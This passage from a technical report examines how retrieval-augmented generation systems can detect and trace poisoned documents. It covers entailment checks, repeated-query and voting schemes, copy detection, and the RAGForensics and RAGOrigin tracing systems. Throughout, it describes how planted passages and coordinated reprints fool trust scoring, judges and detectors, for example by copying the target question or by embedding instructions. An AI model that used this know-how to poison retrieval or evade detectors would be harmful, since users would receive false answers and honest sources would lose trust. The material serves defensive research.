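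The thesis combined this check with two other defences. One is a retrieval filter that favours passages from files on an official list and checks each file against a stored fingerprint. The filter gives a passage from a listed, unaltered file a trust value of 2, and a passage it can't trace to the list −1. These values are fixed in advance and do not depend on feedback. The other defence removes graph relations that contradict a table of 145 known values.

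The experiment tested all eight combinations of the three defences on 150 questions. For 72 of the questions, the index contained up to five planted passages that attacked the graph with false claims about when a rule applies. The other 78 questions were clean. The system answered every question three times, giving 216 results on poisoned questions and 234 on clean ones for each combination.

#### How often a pass was right

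According to the thesis, 81.4% of the answers that passed the entailment check were right. This figure averages over very different conditions. With the retrieval filter on, 91% of the answers the system gave were fully correct. Without it, the share was 52% or 53%, depending on whether the graph defence was on, and 17% or 22% on the poisoned questions alone.

With only the retrieval filter, the system answered 98% of the questions, and 91% of its answers were correct. Adding the entailment check cut the share of questions answered to 29% without noticeably raising accuracy above 91%.

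Without the retrieval filter, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the checker cited a planted passage. This is not strong evidence that the planted text made the checker accept them, because the undefended system cited at least one planted passage in every answer to a poisoned question, right or wrong. The count mainly reflects that the wrong answers that passed came from poisoned questions. Many of them were probably incomplete or mixed, since fewer than 5% of poisoned queries ended with the attacker's claim and none of the correct values.

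The entailment model was more confident in these 110 answers than in correct ones, which is better evidence. The thesis uses AUROC to summarise how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones among those that passed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

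Without the retrieval filter, the AUROC was 0.21, so in about 79% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the incorrect answer had the higher confidence. An operator who raised the required confidence as a precaution would have removed correct answers first. With the filter on, the AUROC was 0.58. Among answers that passed and cited no planted passage, it was 0.81, which suggests that the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to correctness when the evidence isn't planted.

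#### A judge with a negative J

The published rates also allow a rough estimate of f and m under attack. With no defence, 42% of the answers to poisoned questions were fully correct and 58% were not. With only the entailment check, 4.6% of the poisoned queries produced a correct answer that passed, and 23.1% produced an incorrect answer that passed. If the check judged the same mix of answers as the undefended system produced, it passed 11% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones.

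That corresponds to f = 0.89 and m = 0.40, so J = 1 − m − f is about −0.29, which means the check did worse on these questions than a random one would. This is approximate because the two conditions were separate runs, but the same calculation with the graph defence on in both gives the same J.

This is partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and failed almost everything that wasn't close to a literal quotation. Passage-level citations should let more correct answers through, but a planted passage would still support the false answer derived from it.

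### Who would gain and who would lose trust

The thesis did not use the check to update trust. Suppose a system did, raising its trust in every cited document when an answer passes and lowering it when the answer fails. The stair example would then have these possible outcomes:

| The answer gives | It cites | Verdict | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mm (false) | The planted passage | Entailment | The planted passage gains |
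| 900 mm (false) | Both documents | Conflict | Both lose |
| 800 mm (true) | Both documents | Conflict | Both lose |
| 800 mm (true) | The honest document | Entailment, if the wording is close | The honest document gains |
| 800 mm (true) | The honest document | Neutral, if the wording differs | The honest document loses |

In the first case, the poisoner gets credit and the honest document's trust doesn't change. Under this rule, an honest source that disagrees with the poison loses trust only if the answer cites both. It then loses as much as the poisoner does, even when the answer is true. A stricter rule might compare every retrieved document with the accepted answer and lower trust in those that contradict it. The honest document would then lose trust in the first case too, because its correct information contradicts the accepted answer.

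In the thesis's main batch of runs, however, the check never returned a contradiction or a conflict, and every answer it withheld had a neutral verdict. An honest source in this system would therefore have lost trust mainly because the check couldn't confirm its wording, whether or not anyone had attacked the question. Open contradictions may have been rarer because the planted passages mostly disputed when a rule applies instead of stating a different number.

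With only the entailment check on, the system withheld 72% of its answers to poisoned questions and about 79% of its answers to clean ones (the second figure is calculated from the published totals). Documents used only for clean questions would therefore have had a slightly worse record than those used for poisoned questions. Of the 108 answers that passed, about 60 were to poisoned questions. If these cited planted passages as consistently as the undefended system did, the poisoner would have shared the credit for more than half of the answers that passed.

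One remedy is to treat "neutral" as no verdict and update trust only after an entailment or a contradiction. On the thesis's data, this would have ended the false distrust, since there were no contradictions. But the planted passages would still have gained trust from every answer they supported, and nothing would have lowered it.

Other evidence suggests that neutral verdicts on correct answers are common where answers paraphrase their sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes a checker that arranges an entailment model's results into a graph of claims and evidence. On RAGTruth, it found slightly more of the marked errors than Gemini did with the source (93% against 92%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on 200 pairs of summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 92% of the correct summaries as well as 96% of the hallucinated ones. Such a check would favour sources that the answering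 model tends to quote over equally accurate ones that it tends to summarise.

The retrieval filter in the LightRAG thesis avoids these errors because it ignores content, but it can still wrongly distrust a genuine document. The thesis added a genuine 2026 amendment to the regulations without putting it on the official list, then asked 20 questions that depended on it. The filter treated the amendment as poisoned and kept its passages out of the prompt. The system still answered 17 of the 20 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and 3 when it was absent, because the amendment's wording reached the prompt through the graph's descriptions, which don't record the document they came from. The filter did no harm here only because it failed to block this route, which planted claims also used.

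### Several sources in one prompt

A judge that sees the retrieved documents could also be asked which of them to believe. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how well models do this when one source backs its claim with impossible statistics. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of the same quantity, and then produced their own estimate. The three scenarios covered customer retention, returns on advertising and disease prevalence.

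Only one source's message varied. It could be a bare number, a plausible method with valid statistics, or the same method with statistics that the described study could not have produced. In the retention scenario, the impossible version included a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. At a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

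When the models saw only the claim and were told to review the statistics, they criticised it every time. They also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only criticisms that named the actual flaw. All six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of cases. They were less reliable on an implausibly high correlation in the disease scenario (20% to 97%) and mostly missed a p-value that was too small for the test in the advertising scenario (0% to 23%).

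In the four-source chat, Pradhan and Goley measured how far a model's estimate moved towards the source in question:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}.$$

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from the source, and c is the average of the other sources that take a side. An SPI of 0 means the estimate matches the others' average, and 1 means it matches the source's figure. For example, if the others average 82%, the source gives 49% and the model estimates 55%, the SPI is 27/33, or about 0.82.

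When the source stood alone against the others, adding impossible statistics to its method raised its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but then settled on an estimate close to the source's. In the other two scenarios, models questioned the statistic in at most about 6% of cases.

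Pradhan and Goley also asked models directly which source they would rely on most. The models chose the source with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when that source gave only a bare number. Most of that difference comes from the source's plausible description of a method, because the models still chose it 62% to 98% of the time when it described the method but gave no statistics. Opus 4.5 discounted the impossible statistics somewhat, choosing the source 84% of the time when it included them and 97% when it gave no statistics. The other models showed little or no sign of this.

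These were short chat messages with no planted documents or lasting trust scores, but an attacker could easily use the same trick. The fabricated events and authorities in ToxicRAG already serve a similar purpose. A judge that compares documents might then credit the poisoned one for its apparent rigour and mark down the honest source that disagrees with it.

Checking each document on its own would let the models spot the flaw again, but a rule that marked down every document the model criticised would mark down all of them. The system would need to act only on specific faults that something other than the model can confirm, such as a program that recomputes a confidence interval from the sample size.

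Better instructions did not solve the problem in the four-source setting either. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had no meaningful effect. A checklist that named the exact statistical tests to perform made some models trust the impossible statistics less, but all of those models also trusted valid statistics less.

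## Agreement as the check: repeated queries and cross-checked sources

An agreement check compares the results of repeating one query, or of asking several sources the same question, and treats a match as a sign that the results are right. It therefore needs no judge that understands the documents.

### Asking the same question twice

*Don't Blindly Trust It* tests the repeated query on agents that search a Wikipedia-like collection to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one page. The test environment corrupts some of the search results. In its default form of corruption, it returns an off-target paragraph instead of the requested text. The "re-query verifier" is the word-overlap test described earlier, with its threshold of 0.5. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two results it draws for a search, the overlap (known as the Jaccard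 index) is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

(This J is not Youden's index.) "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" share four of six distinct words, so they pass with a score of 0.67 despite giving different years. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "It was opened to traffic in 1932" share three of nine, so they fail with 0.33 although they agree. The crudeness of this test probably mattered little in the experiment, because two clean results for one query would normally be the same passage.

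The researchers ran the verifier at three corruption rates. The counts of accepted results come from runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give the change in F1 for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. F1 measures how well the words of the agent's answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The column of discarded clean results is an illustrative calculation that does not appear in the study.

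| Corruption rate | Results accepted | Share accepted | Clean results discarded (estimate) | Change in F1, Qwen | Change in F1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 527 of 1,043 | 51% | 28% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 257 of 1,106 | 23% | 54% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 106 of 1,279 | 8% | 72% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

At all three rates, the verifier accepted none of the results that the simulator had labelled corrupted, but it still made Llama perform worse.

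#### The clean results it threw away

The study does not specify how it applied the corruption rates. If the simulator corrupts each draw independently with probability c, both draws are clean with probability (1 − c)², which is 49%, 25% and 9% for the three rates. Chance could explain the differences between these and the observed shares of 51%, 23% and 8%, so the assumption of independence looks reasonable.

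Without the verifier, the agent would have received the first result. A clean first result passes the check only if the second draw is also clean, so the verifier should reject a share c of the clean results. The estimates in the table use the observed acceptances instead of this expected share. At 50% corruption, about 553 of the 1,106 first results were clean, and the verifier accepted 257 of them, so it rejected about 296, or 54%. These were more than a third of its 849 rejections.

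After each rejection, the agent must search again or answer from memory. In a separate condition without search results, Qwen scored 22.3 F1 and Llama scored 2.9. Llama could therefore answer little from memory when the verifier removed its evidence, whether that evidence was good or bad.

The same pattern appeared within Qwen. At 70% corruption, the verifier raised Qwen's success rate by 50 points on the 60 questions (out of 300) that Qwen could answer without search results, and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. This split exaggerates the contrast because it selects the easy questions by whether Qwen succeeds without results, which is the situation the verifier puts it in. When the researchers split the questions by whether Qwen could answer them directly from memory, the changes were +27.4 and −1.3 points. They call the evidence directional because it missed the statistical threshold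 they had set in advance.

A much simpler remedy, a prompt warning the agent about unreliable tools, did about as well. It improved Qwen's F1 by 4.9, 2.9 and 5.7 points at the three corruption rates and Llama's by 3.2, 4.6 and 1.4, without discarding anything.

#### Why it had no false accepts

Assuming again that the draws are independent, both results were corrupted in roughly 1,000 of the pairs across the three settings, and the verifier accepted none of them. Two off-target paragraphs rarely resemble each other. A poisoned document, however, stays in the collection, and a retriever that finds it once will normally find it again, so the two draws would match perfectly.

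The study's calculator experiment contains this kind of persistent error. When the agent repeats a calculation, the corrupted calculator returns the same wrong value, so repeating the calculation could not have exposed the error. The researchers did not report testing the verifier in this experiment.

#### If each rejection counted against the source

The environment in this study keeps no trust scores. Suppose a retrieval system compared a source's result with a second one from elsewhere in the collection, and gave the source a bad verdict whenever they failed to match. With the estimated false-alarm rates and a miss rate of zero, the two imaginary sources from the earlier calculations (one wrong 5% of the time, the other 60%) would receive these shares of bad verdicts:

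| Corruption in the second result | Honest source | Poisoning source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 71% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 56% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 73% | 89% | 0.15 |

The honest source's record now depends mostly on how often everything else is corrupted. At a 50% corruption rate, even a check that never accepts a corrupted result would give the honest source more bad verdicts than good ones.

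The damage would grow in a system that also chooses sources by their record. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a loop that updates each source's reliability and usefulness scores after every query, then picks sources for the next query in proportion to usefulness. The updates come from scores for the retrieved documents rather than from repeated queries. If mismatches drove the updates instead, an honest source in a heavily poisoned collection would be picked less often and have fewer chances to recover.

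The system could instead treat a mismatch as no verdict and update trust only after a match. This would work well in the simulated setting, because corrupted results never matched and so would never increase trust. It stops working when false results match one another.

### Letting the sources vote

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, compare different sources instead of repeated draws. Their system, RA-RAG (reliability-aware RAG), estimates how reliable each source is without correct answers to check against. Given a set of questions, it works as follows.

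1. A language model answers each question from each source's documents separately. It can abstain if the source has nothing relevant.
2. The system takes a vote on every question, with each source's answer carrying a weight. All weights are equal at the start.
3. It computes ŵ, the share of a source's answers that match the winning answers. This is the source's estimated reliability.
4. It gives each source a new weight, v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and returns to step 2 until the estimates settle.

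With four sources, one that always matches the vote gets a weight of 3, one that matches half the time gets 1, and one that matches a quarter of the time gets 0. When a user later asks a question, RA-RAG queries only a limited number of sources, chosen for reliability and relevance, and picks one of their answers by another weighted vote.

The method comes from crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same items and some are careless. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, proved bounds on the error rate of weighted majority votes and showed that the iterated version approximates the best possible rule. Their analysis uses the Dawid-Skene model, which assumes that workers make mistakes independently given the true label.

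Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on sources that satisfy this condition. They constructed the sources independently, and when they wanted a source to get a question wrong, they gave it one of nine wrong answers at random. RA-RAG consistently outperformed the comparison methods when the sources differed in reliability. It also stayed efficient as the number of sources grew, because it consults only a few for each question.

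Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct under these conditions. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time. They are both right on 36% of questions and give the same wrong answer on only 1.8% (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 9), so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. Even if each source were right only 30% of the time, they would be right in 62% of the cases where they agree. But if the second source simply copies the first, their shared answer is right 60% of the time, the same as the first source alone. The tests support RA-RAG for independent sources with scattered errors, but give little evidence of how well it would handle an attacker who plants one false claim under several names.

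### Two reprints against one honest source

Suppose a system has three sources and ten questions. Sources A and B reprint the same false claims on four of the questions and are right about the other six. Source C is right about all ten. The weights in this example follow from the formula above.

In the first vote, all three sources agree on six questions, and A and B outvote C on the other four.

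| Source | True accuracy | Estimated reliability ŵ | New weight v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Outlet B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Honest source C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The estimates are the reverse of the truth. On the disputed questions, the false answer leads by two votes to one before the reweighting and by 4 to 0.8 afterwards. The same answers win in the next round, so the estimates stop changing. A longer list of questions with the same 60/40 split would give the same result.

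C also loses influence on questions that the attacker never targeted. If A makes an ordinary mistake on a new question and B has nothing on the subject, A's answer beats C's by 2 to 0.8. If all three sources have relevant documents and the system consults only its two most reliable sources, it will not consult C.

The outcome depends on which sources win the first vote. If three independent honest sources were right about all ten questions, they would outvote the two reprints by three to two. Each honest source would then have a weight of 4 and each reprint a weight of 2, so the lead on the disputed questions would grow to 12 against 4. Reweighting makes answers more accurate when independent sources are plentiful and less accurate when they are scarce, which gives an attacker a reason to choose obscure subjects.

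Hwang and colleagues do not mention copying or dependent sources among the limitations of their method. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a related defence that looks for groups of documents that don't contradict one another, explicitly presumes a coherent majority free of contradictions. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) notes that RA-RAG estimates a single number for each source. In the example, a single number cannot record that A and B are accurate on six questions and false on a particular four, so their accurate pages increase trust in the planted ones.

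### Subtracting the agreement that proves nothing

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, try to reward agreement only when it is informative. Their system breaks a draft summary into single claims, such as "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays", and records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. It judges each source on claims built from the other sources' documents, so that a source can't choose the claims it is judged on.

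To score source i against source j, the system measures how often they take the same stance on the same claim, then subtracts how often i's stance on one claim matches j's stance on a different claim. Two sources that support everything always agree on both measures, so they score zero. Jiang and colleagues call this peer prediction, after a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. In their experiments, scoring by majority rated a coordinated bloc of sources the most reliable, whereas peer prediction gave it a very low score.

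Their proof that honesty is rewarded, however, assumes that the sources' stances are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Copied claims violate this assumption. Suppose there are many claims, half of them true. A and B are wrong about the same 40%, with errors falling equally on true and false claims, while C is always right. The scores below for this version of the example are again calculated for illustration.

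| Pair | Same claim | Different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, or B and C | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| A and B, if B copies A | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A and B, if their errors were independent | 52% | 50% | 0.02 |

Each source's final score is its average score against the other two. With independent errors, A and B would each score 0.06 and C would score 0.10, so the honest source would rank first. With copying, A and B each score 0.30 and C still scores 0.10. Subtracting chance agreement exposes a bloc that says yes to everything, but not two outlets that print the same varied mixture of true and false claims, unless there are enough independent sources to lower those outlets' averages.

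### Finding the copies

Database researchers faced this problem long before RAG, when they combined conflicting records from many websites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains why shared false values suggest copying much more strongly than shared true ones. Accurate sources will share many true values even without copying, but independent sources will rarely make the same mistakes.

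In the example, if A and B were independent and each chose at random among nine wrong answers, they would have a 1 in 6,561 chance of matching on all four questions, even given that both were wrong on all four. The system can use this clue only if it knows which answers are false, but detecting copying is meant to help it find that out. The 2009 paper proposes estimating the true values, the accuracy of the sources and the dependence between sources in turn, repeating until the estimates are consistent.

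With only three sources, this may not be enough. A and B agree on four questions and C differs, but the same pattern would appear if A and B were independently right and C had made four mistakes. An estimate that starts from the majority will treat the shared answers as true and will not flag them as suspicious.

A larger collection gives a system more evidence of copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes five sources, two of which copy a third. These three can outvote the two independent sources, but the false values they share reveal the copying. A system might also learn that two outlets copy each other on popular subjects, where independent sources outvote them, and apply this on obscure subjects where they would otherwise win. An attacker could avoid that by coordinating only on the target questions. The 2009 paper adds that a clear difference between a source's accuracy on the items it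 shares with another source and its accuracy on the rest suggests partial copying. Using this clue again requires some knowledge of which items are true.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that several sites may also copy from one original, or a site may copy from another that is itself a copier. Some later methods therefore estimate correlations between sources in general instead of looking for pairs in which one source copies the other.

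#### What a detected copy should count for

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates how much a further report should raise confidence in a claim when the dependence between reports is known. If reports are right 65% of the time and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, one report supporting it makes it 65% likely. A second, independent report that agrees raises this to 78%, while a verbatim copy leaves it at 65%. If the second report agrees but is partly dependent on the first, the result is between these values, and is lower when the dependence is stronger.

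In the three-source example, a system that detected that B was a copy of A would count them as one source, so the four disputed questions would be tied at one vote each. If it left the ties out of the reliability estimate, it would rate all three sources equally, because they agree on the other six questions. C would no longer lose trust for being right, but the system would still have no way to choose between the two answers to each disputed question.

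Language models do not reliably discount repeated evidence on their own. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that answer from retrieved text prefer several paraphrases of one piece of evidence to independent pieces when nothing in the prompt contradicts them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested model judges with 80 false claims about invented people, so training could not have supplied the answers. Each claim appeared alone or with up to ten identical reports, which the prompt attributed to different made-up outlets. The judges accepted false claims more often when copies were included. A note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, and so counted as one source, helped only some of the judges.

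Using several models as voters has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that their ten LLM judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

A more direct approach is to ask where each report comes from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to trace each cited source to its "evidence root" and count the distinct roots. Two outlets that republish one press release share a root, while two reporters who cover the same event independently have different ones. The model would count A and B as a single source if their pages credited the original or shared its wording. But an attacker who writes both pages can reword one and invent a separate interview for each, and the model would then count two roots.

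## Tracing a wrong answer to the documents behind it

Agreement checks compare sources directly, but a judge or a user report assesses only the answer. The system still has to work out which documents in the prompt caused a wrong answer. If it misidentifies them, it lowers its trust in honest documents that didn't cause the error.

### Three rules for one wrong answer

Suppose a system retrieves five documents for the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Two are planted passages claiming that Tim Cook has taken the job. The other three are honest: a news report that names Sam Altman, a profile of Cook's career at Apple, and a history of OpenAI that doesn't mention its CEO. The system answers "Tim Cook, known for running Apple", citing one planted passage and the profile. A user reports the answer as wrong. Three simple rules would then blame these documents:

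| Document | Blame all | Blame those cited | Blame those whose removal changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planted passage B | Yes | No | No |
| News report naming Altman | Yes | No | No |
| Profile of Cook | Yes | Yes | No |
| History of OpenAI | Yes | No | No |

Blaming all five documents penalises both planted passages but also three honest documents, including the one with the right answer. In the earlier calculation, this rule nearly tripled an honest source's rate of bad verdicts.

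Blaming every cited document avoids blaming the news report and the history. But it wrongly blames the profile, which supplied only a true background detail, and misses passage B, which the model did not need to cite. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a version of this rule by asking the model to explain which texts it had used. The rule missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG passages but wrongly blamed at most 2.6% of honest texts. However, the system in that test gave short answers, which left little room for citing background pages.

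The removal rule, usually called leave-one-out, blames nobody here, because when the system removes one planted passage the other still makes the claim. *AttriBoT* (2024) expresses the rule as a score for each document:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

R is the response, Q is the question, C is the full set of documents and s_i is the document removed. If removing passage A lowers the probability of "Tim Cook" only from 0.90 to 0.88, A's score is 0.02. If A were the only planted passage and the probability fell to 0.05, its score would be 2.9. The same weakness appears in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides credit among cooperating AI agents. Removing one agent changes nothing when every agent has an identical clone.

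The rule works better when there is only one planted passage, but it can still blame a legitimate document. The profile might make the planted claim more believable by establishing that Cook is an experienced chief executive. If removing the profile changes the answer back to Altman, the rule blames the profile too.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handle duplicates better. They average a document's effect over every order in which the system could add the documents. If either of two planted passages is enough to produce the false answer and nothing else matters, whichever is added first makes the difference. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame and the other documents get none. But the exact calculation covers every subset of the documents, and there are 32 subsets for five documents and more than a million for twenty. According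 to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), this is feasible only for small sets. Leave-one-out is much faster, but *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes it as less robust because real systems don't always filter out duplicates.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested ContextCite and AttriBoT, which trace an answer by removing parts of the context, against nine attacks on Natural Questions. ContextCite wrongly flagged 24% to 36% of honest texts and AttriBoT 30% to 47%, and both missed at least 24% of the poisoned texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to relying on a single measure of a text's contribution. Duplication probably made them worse, because each target question had five planted passages.

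### RAGForensics: asking a model about each document

RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from a question and the answer that a user has reported as wrong.

1. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question, leaving out any that it has already flagged.
2. It shows each text to a language model, together with the question and the reported answer. The prompt asks whether the text tries to induce that answer, "regardless of whether it is correct".
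3. It flags the text as poisoned if the model says yes and counts it as benign if the model says no.
4. It repeats these steps until it has five benign texts, then removes the flagged ones from the collection.

In the example, the model would flag both planted passages because they support "Tim Cook". It should clear the news report, the profile and the history. The system would then replace the flagged passages with two newly fetched texts and check those too, so it can find planted passages that didn't make the original top five.

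The researchers tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing searches. They used two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants an instruction to give the false answer. For each combination of dataset and attack, they collected 50 successful attacks, normally with five planted texts per question. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics found 96.8% to 100% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the honest ones.

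The false-positive rate appears to cover only the honest texts that RAGForensics examined, about five per report. If so, it wrongly flagged one honest text in every 50 reports at best and one in every seven at worst. That may be acceptable for an occasional clean-up, but a trust system that processes thousands of reports would accumulate many such errors.

The researchers also tested RAGForensics against an attacker who adapted the planted texts. In one version, each planted text included a claim that it would lead the model to the correct answer. In another, each contained the correct answer alongside the false one. RAGForensics still missed less than 5% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged less than 5% of the clean ones.

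Later tests were less favourable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, re-implemented RAGForensics with three small open models as judges. It detected 85% to 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks, depending on the model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues, who include everyone who built RAGForensics, found that it did badly against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, it missed 61% to 80% of planted texts in four such attacks, because instructions inside the texts misled the judge.

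### RAGOrigin: scoring the documents and splitting them

Zhang and colleagues built RAGOrigin to avoid depending on one model's judgement of each text. It first determines how many texts to examine. To do this, it ranks the collection by similarity to the question, splits the ranking into blocks of five, and has the model answer from one block at a time. It stops once at least half of the blocks tried fail to reproduce the reported answer. If five planted texts fill the first block and the second contains only honest texts, RAGOrigin examines ten texts.

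It then measures three things for each text u:

- ES, the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question.
- SC, how easily a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- GC, how easily the same model can predict the reported answer after reading the text and the question.

SC and GC are average log probabilities, so their scales differ from that of ES. RAGOrigin standardises each measure by subtracting its mean over the examined texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the three results (the bars mark standardised values):

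$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}.$$

RAGOrigin uses k-means clustering to divide the texts into two groups, each containing texts with similar scores. It labels the group with the higher average score as poisoned. The operator doesn't need to choose a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted.

The split labels some texts as poisoned even when none are. Standardising the scores doesn't help, since it discards their absolute values. RAGOrigin therefore depends on an earlier check to recognise reports of wrong answers that weren't caused by an attack.

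The evaluation covered 15 attacks. The nine main attacks included the refusal attacks that defeated RAGForensics. Against these nine, on five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of honest texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. Three other attacks tried to lower the responsibility score, for example by adding an honest passage to each planted text. They raised the false positive rate to at most 4% on Natural Questions. The rate also reached 4% on two of the five datasets for an attack that works only when two planted texts appear together.

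As with RAGForensics, these are percentages of a small number of texts per report. RAGOrigin usually examines at least five honest texts per report, so if it wrongly flags 3% of them, that means at least one wrongly flagged text in about every seven reports.

Both systems also trace a wrong answer to whole texts, which is unfair to an honest page where an attacker has changed one sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) instead tries to find the words that caused the false answer. It hides a suspicious stretch of text, runs the question again and checks whether the false answer disappears. An operator could then repair the page without deleting the rest of it. A trust system would still have to decide whether to lower the site's score for letting the edit through.

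### Wrong answers that no attack caused

A user may report a wrong answer even though nobody has planted anything. The RAGForensics researchers call this non-poisoned feedback, by which they mainly mean errors that a model learned in training. Their system checks for it by removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the model repeats the wrong answer, the system rules out an attack. The researchers give no success rate for this test.

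To check whether poisoned documents caused a reported wrong answer, RAGOrigin puts the question to the model without any documents. If the model gives the same answer, the error probably came from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 wrong answers per dataset from systems without poison, and the check identified 97% of them as not caused by poisoning. That figure doesn't cover the opposite error, in which the check dismisses a real attack because the model gives the attacker's answer even without documents.

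Both checks can mistake an honest but outdated document for an attack. Suppose the model knows the current answer but follows an old news report. RAGForensics removes the report, finds that the answer changes, and reports an attack. RAGOrigin does too, because the model gives a different answer without documents. It may make sense to lower the old page's rank, but not to treat its publisher as an attacker. Going by the 97%, such cases were probably rare among the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues collected, but they could be more common in a collection with many old versions of the same information.

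#### Adding a correct text instead of deleting

Deleting documents can't fix an error that came from the model's training. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore proposes "benign text enhancement", which adds a correct text. The operator first gets the right answer from a person or a more advanced model. A language model then writes a statement of at most 30 words containing that answer, and the system wraps it in a marker identifying it as the latest information. The answering model's instructions tell it to prefer marked texts.

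The system stores the user's question in the collection as a stand-in for the marked statement. When somebody asks the same question again, the retriever finds the stored question because the two closely match, and the system replaces it with the marked statement. The PoisonedRAG attack uses the same trick to get its passages retrieved.

This method can correct an answer without blaming any source, so no honest source loses trust. In the experiments, deleting the flagged texts alone gave correct answers to 40% to 84% of the attacked questions, and adding the marked statement raised this to between 96% and 100%. But these tests used only attacked questions and always combined the statement with deletion, so they don't directly show how well the method corrects non-poisoned feedback, its original purpose. The method also fixes only questions that somebody has already reported, and an attacker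 who learned the marker could put it in planted texts.

### The question copied into the poison

Both evaluations may make tracing look easier than it is. Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned texts in both contain the target question word for word. In the PoisonedRAG data released with RAGOrigin, the question appears in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones. A detector that does little more than search each text for the question can do very well on such data. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on Natural Questions, one such detector caught every PoisonedRAG passage and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean documents. After they deleted the copied question from the passages, it missed 88% of them.

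RAGOrigin seems particularly likely to benefit when a text begins with the question. Its SC measure is high when a model can easily predict the question after reading a text, and here the model can copy it. Including the question also raises ES, the similarity measure. RAGForensics may depend less on the question being there, because its judge is asked about the answer, not the text's resemblance to the question.

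Neither paper includes a control with the copied question removed, and Kumar and Sahaym did not re-test the two tracing systems. In the closest experiment, users asked a paraphrase of the target question, and RAGOrigin still wrongly flagged at most 3% of legitimate texts and missed at most 2% of planted ones. But the planted texts still contained the original question, which would resemble any good paraphrase.

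In a different experiment, RAGOrigin used only GC, without the question-related measures. In the five attacks that aimed at a specific false answer, it still found at least 99% of the planted texts, but it wrongly flagged 8% to 15% of the honest ones. This suggests that if planted texts no longer copied the question, RAGOrigin might still catch most of them but blame several times as many honest texts. That is only an inference, because the planted texts in this experiment were unchanged.

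### When the answer was right

A mistaken report differs from non-poisoned feedback because the reported answer is correct, so there is no error to explain. Suppose the system had answered "Sam Altman" from the same five documents and a user or a faulty judge had marked that answer wrong.

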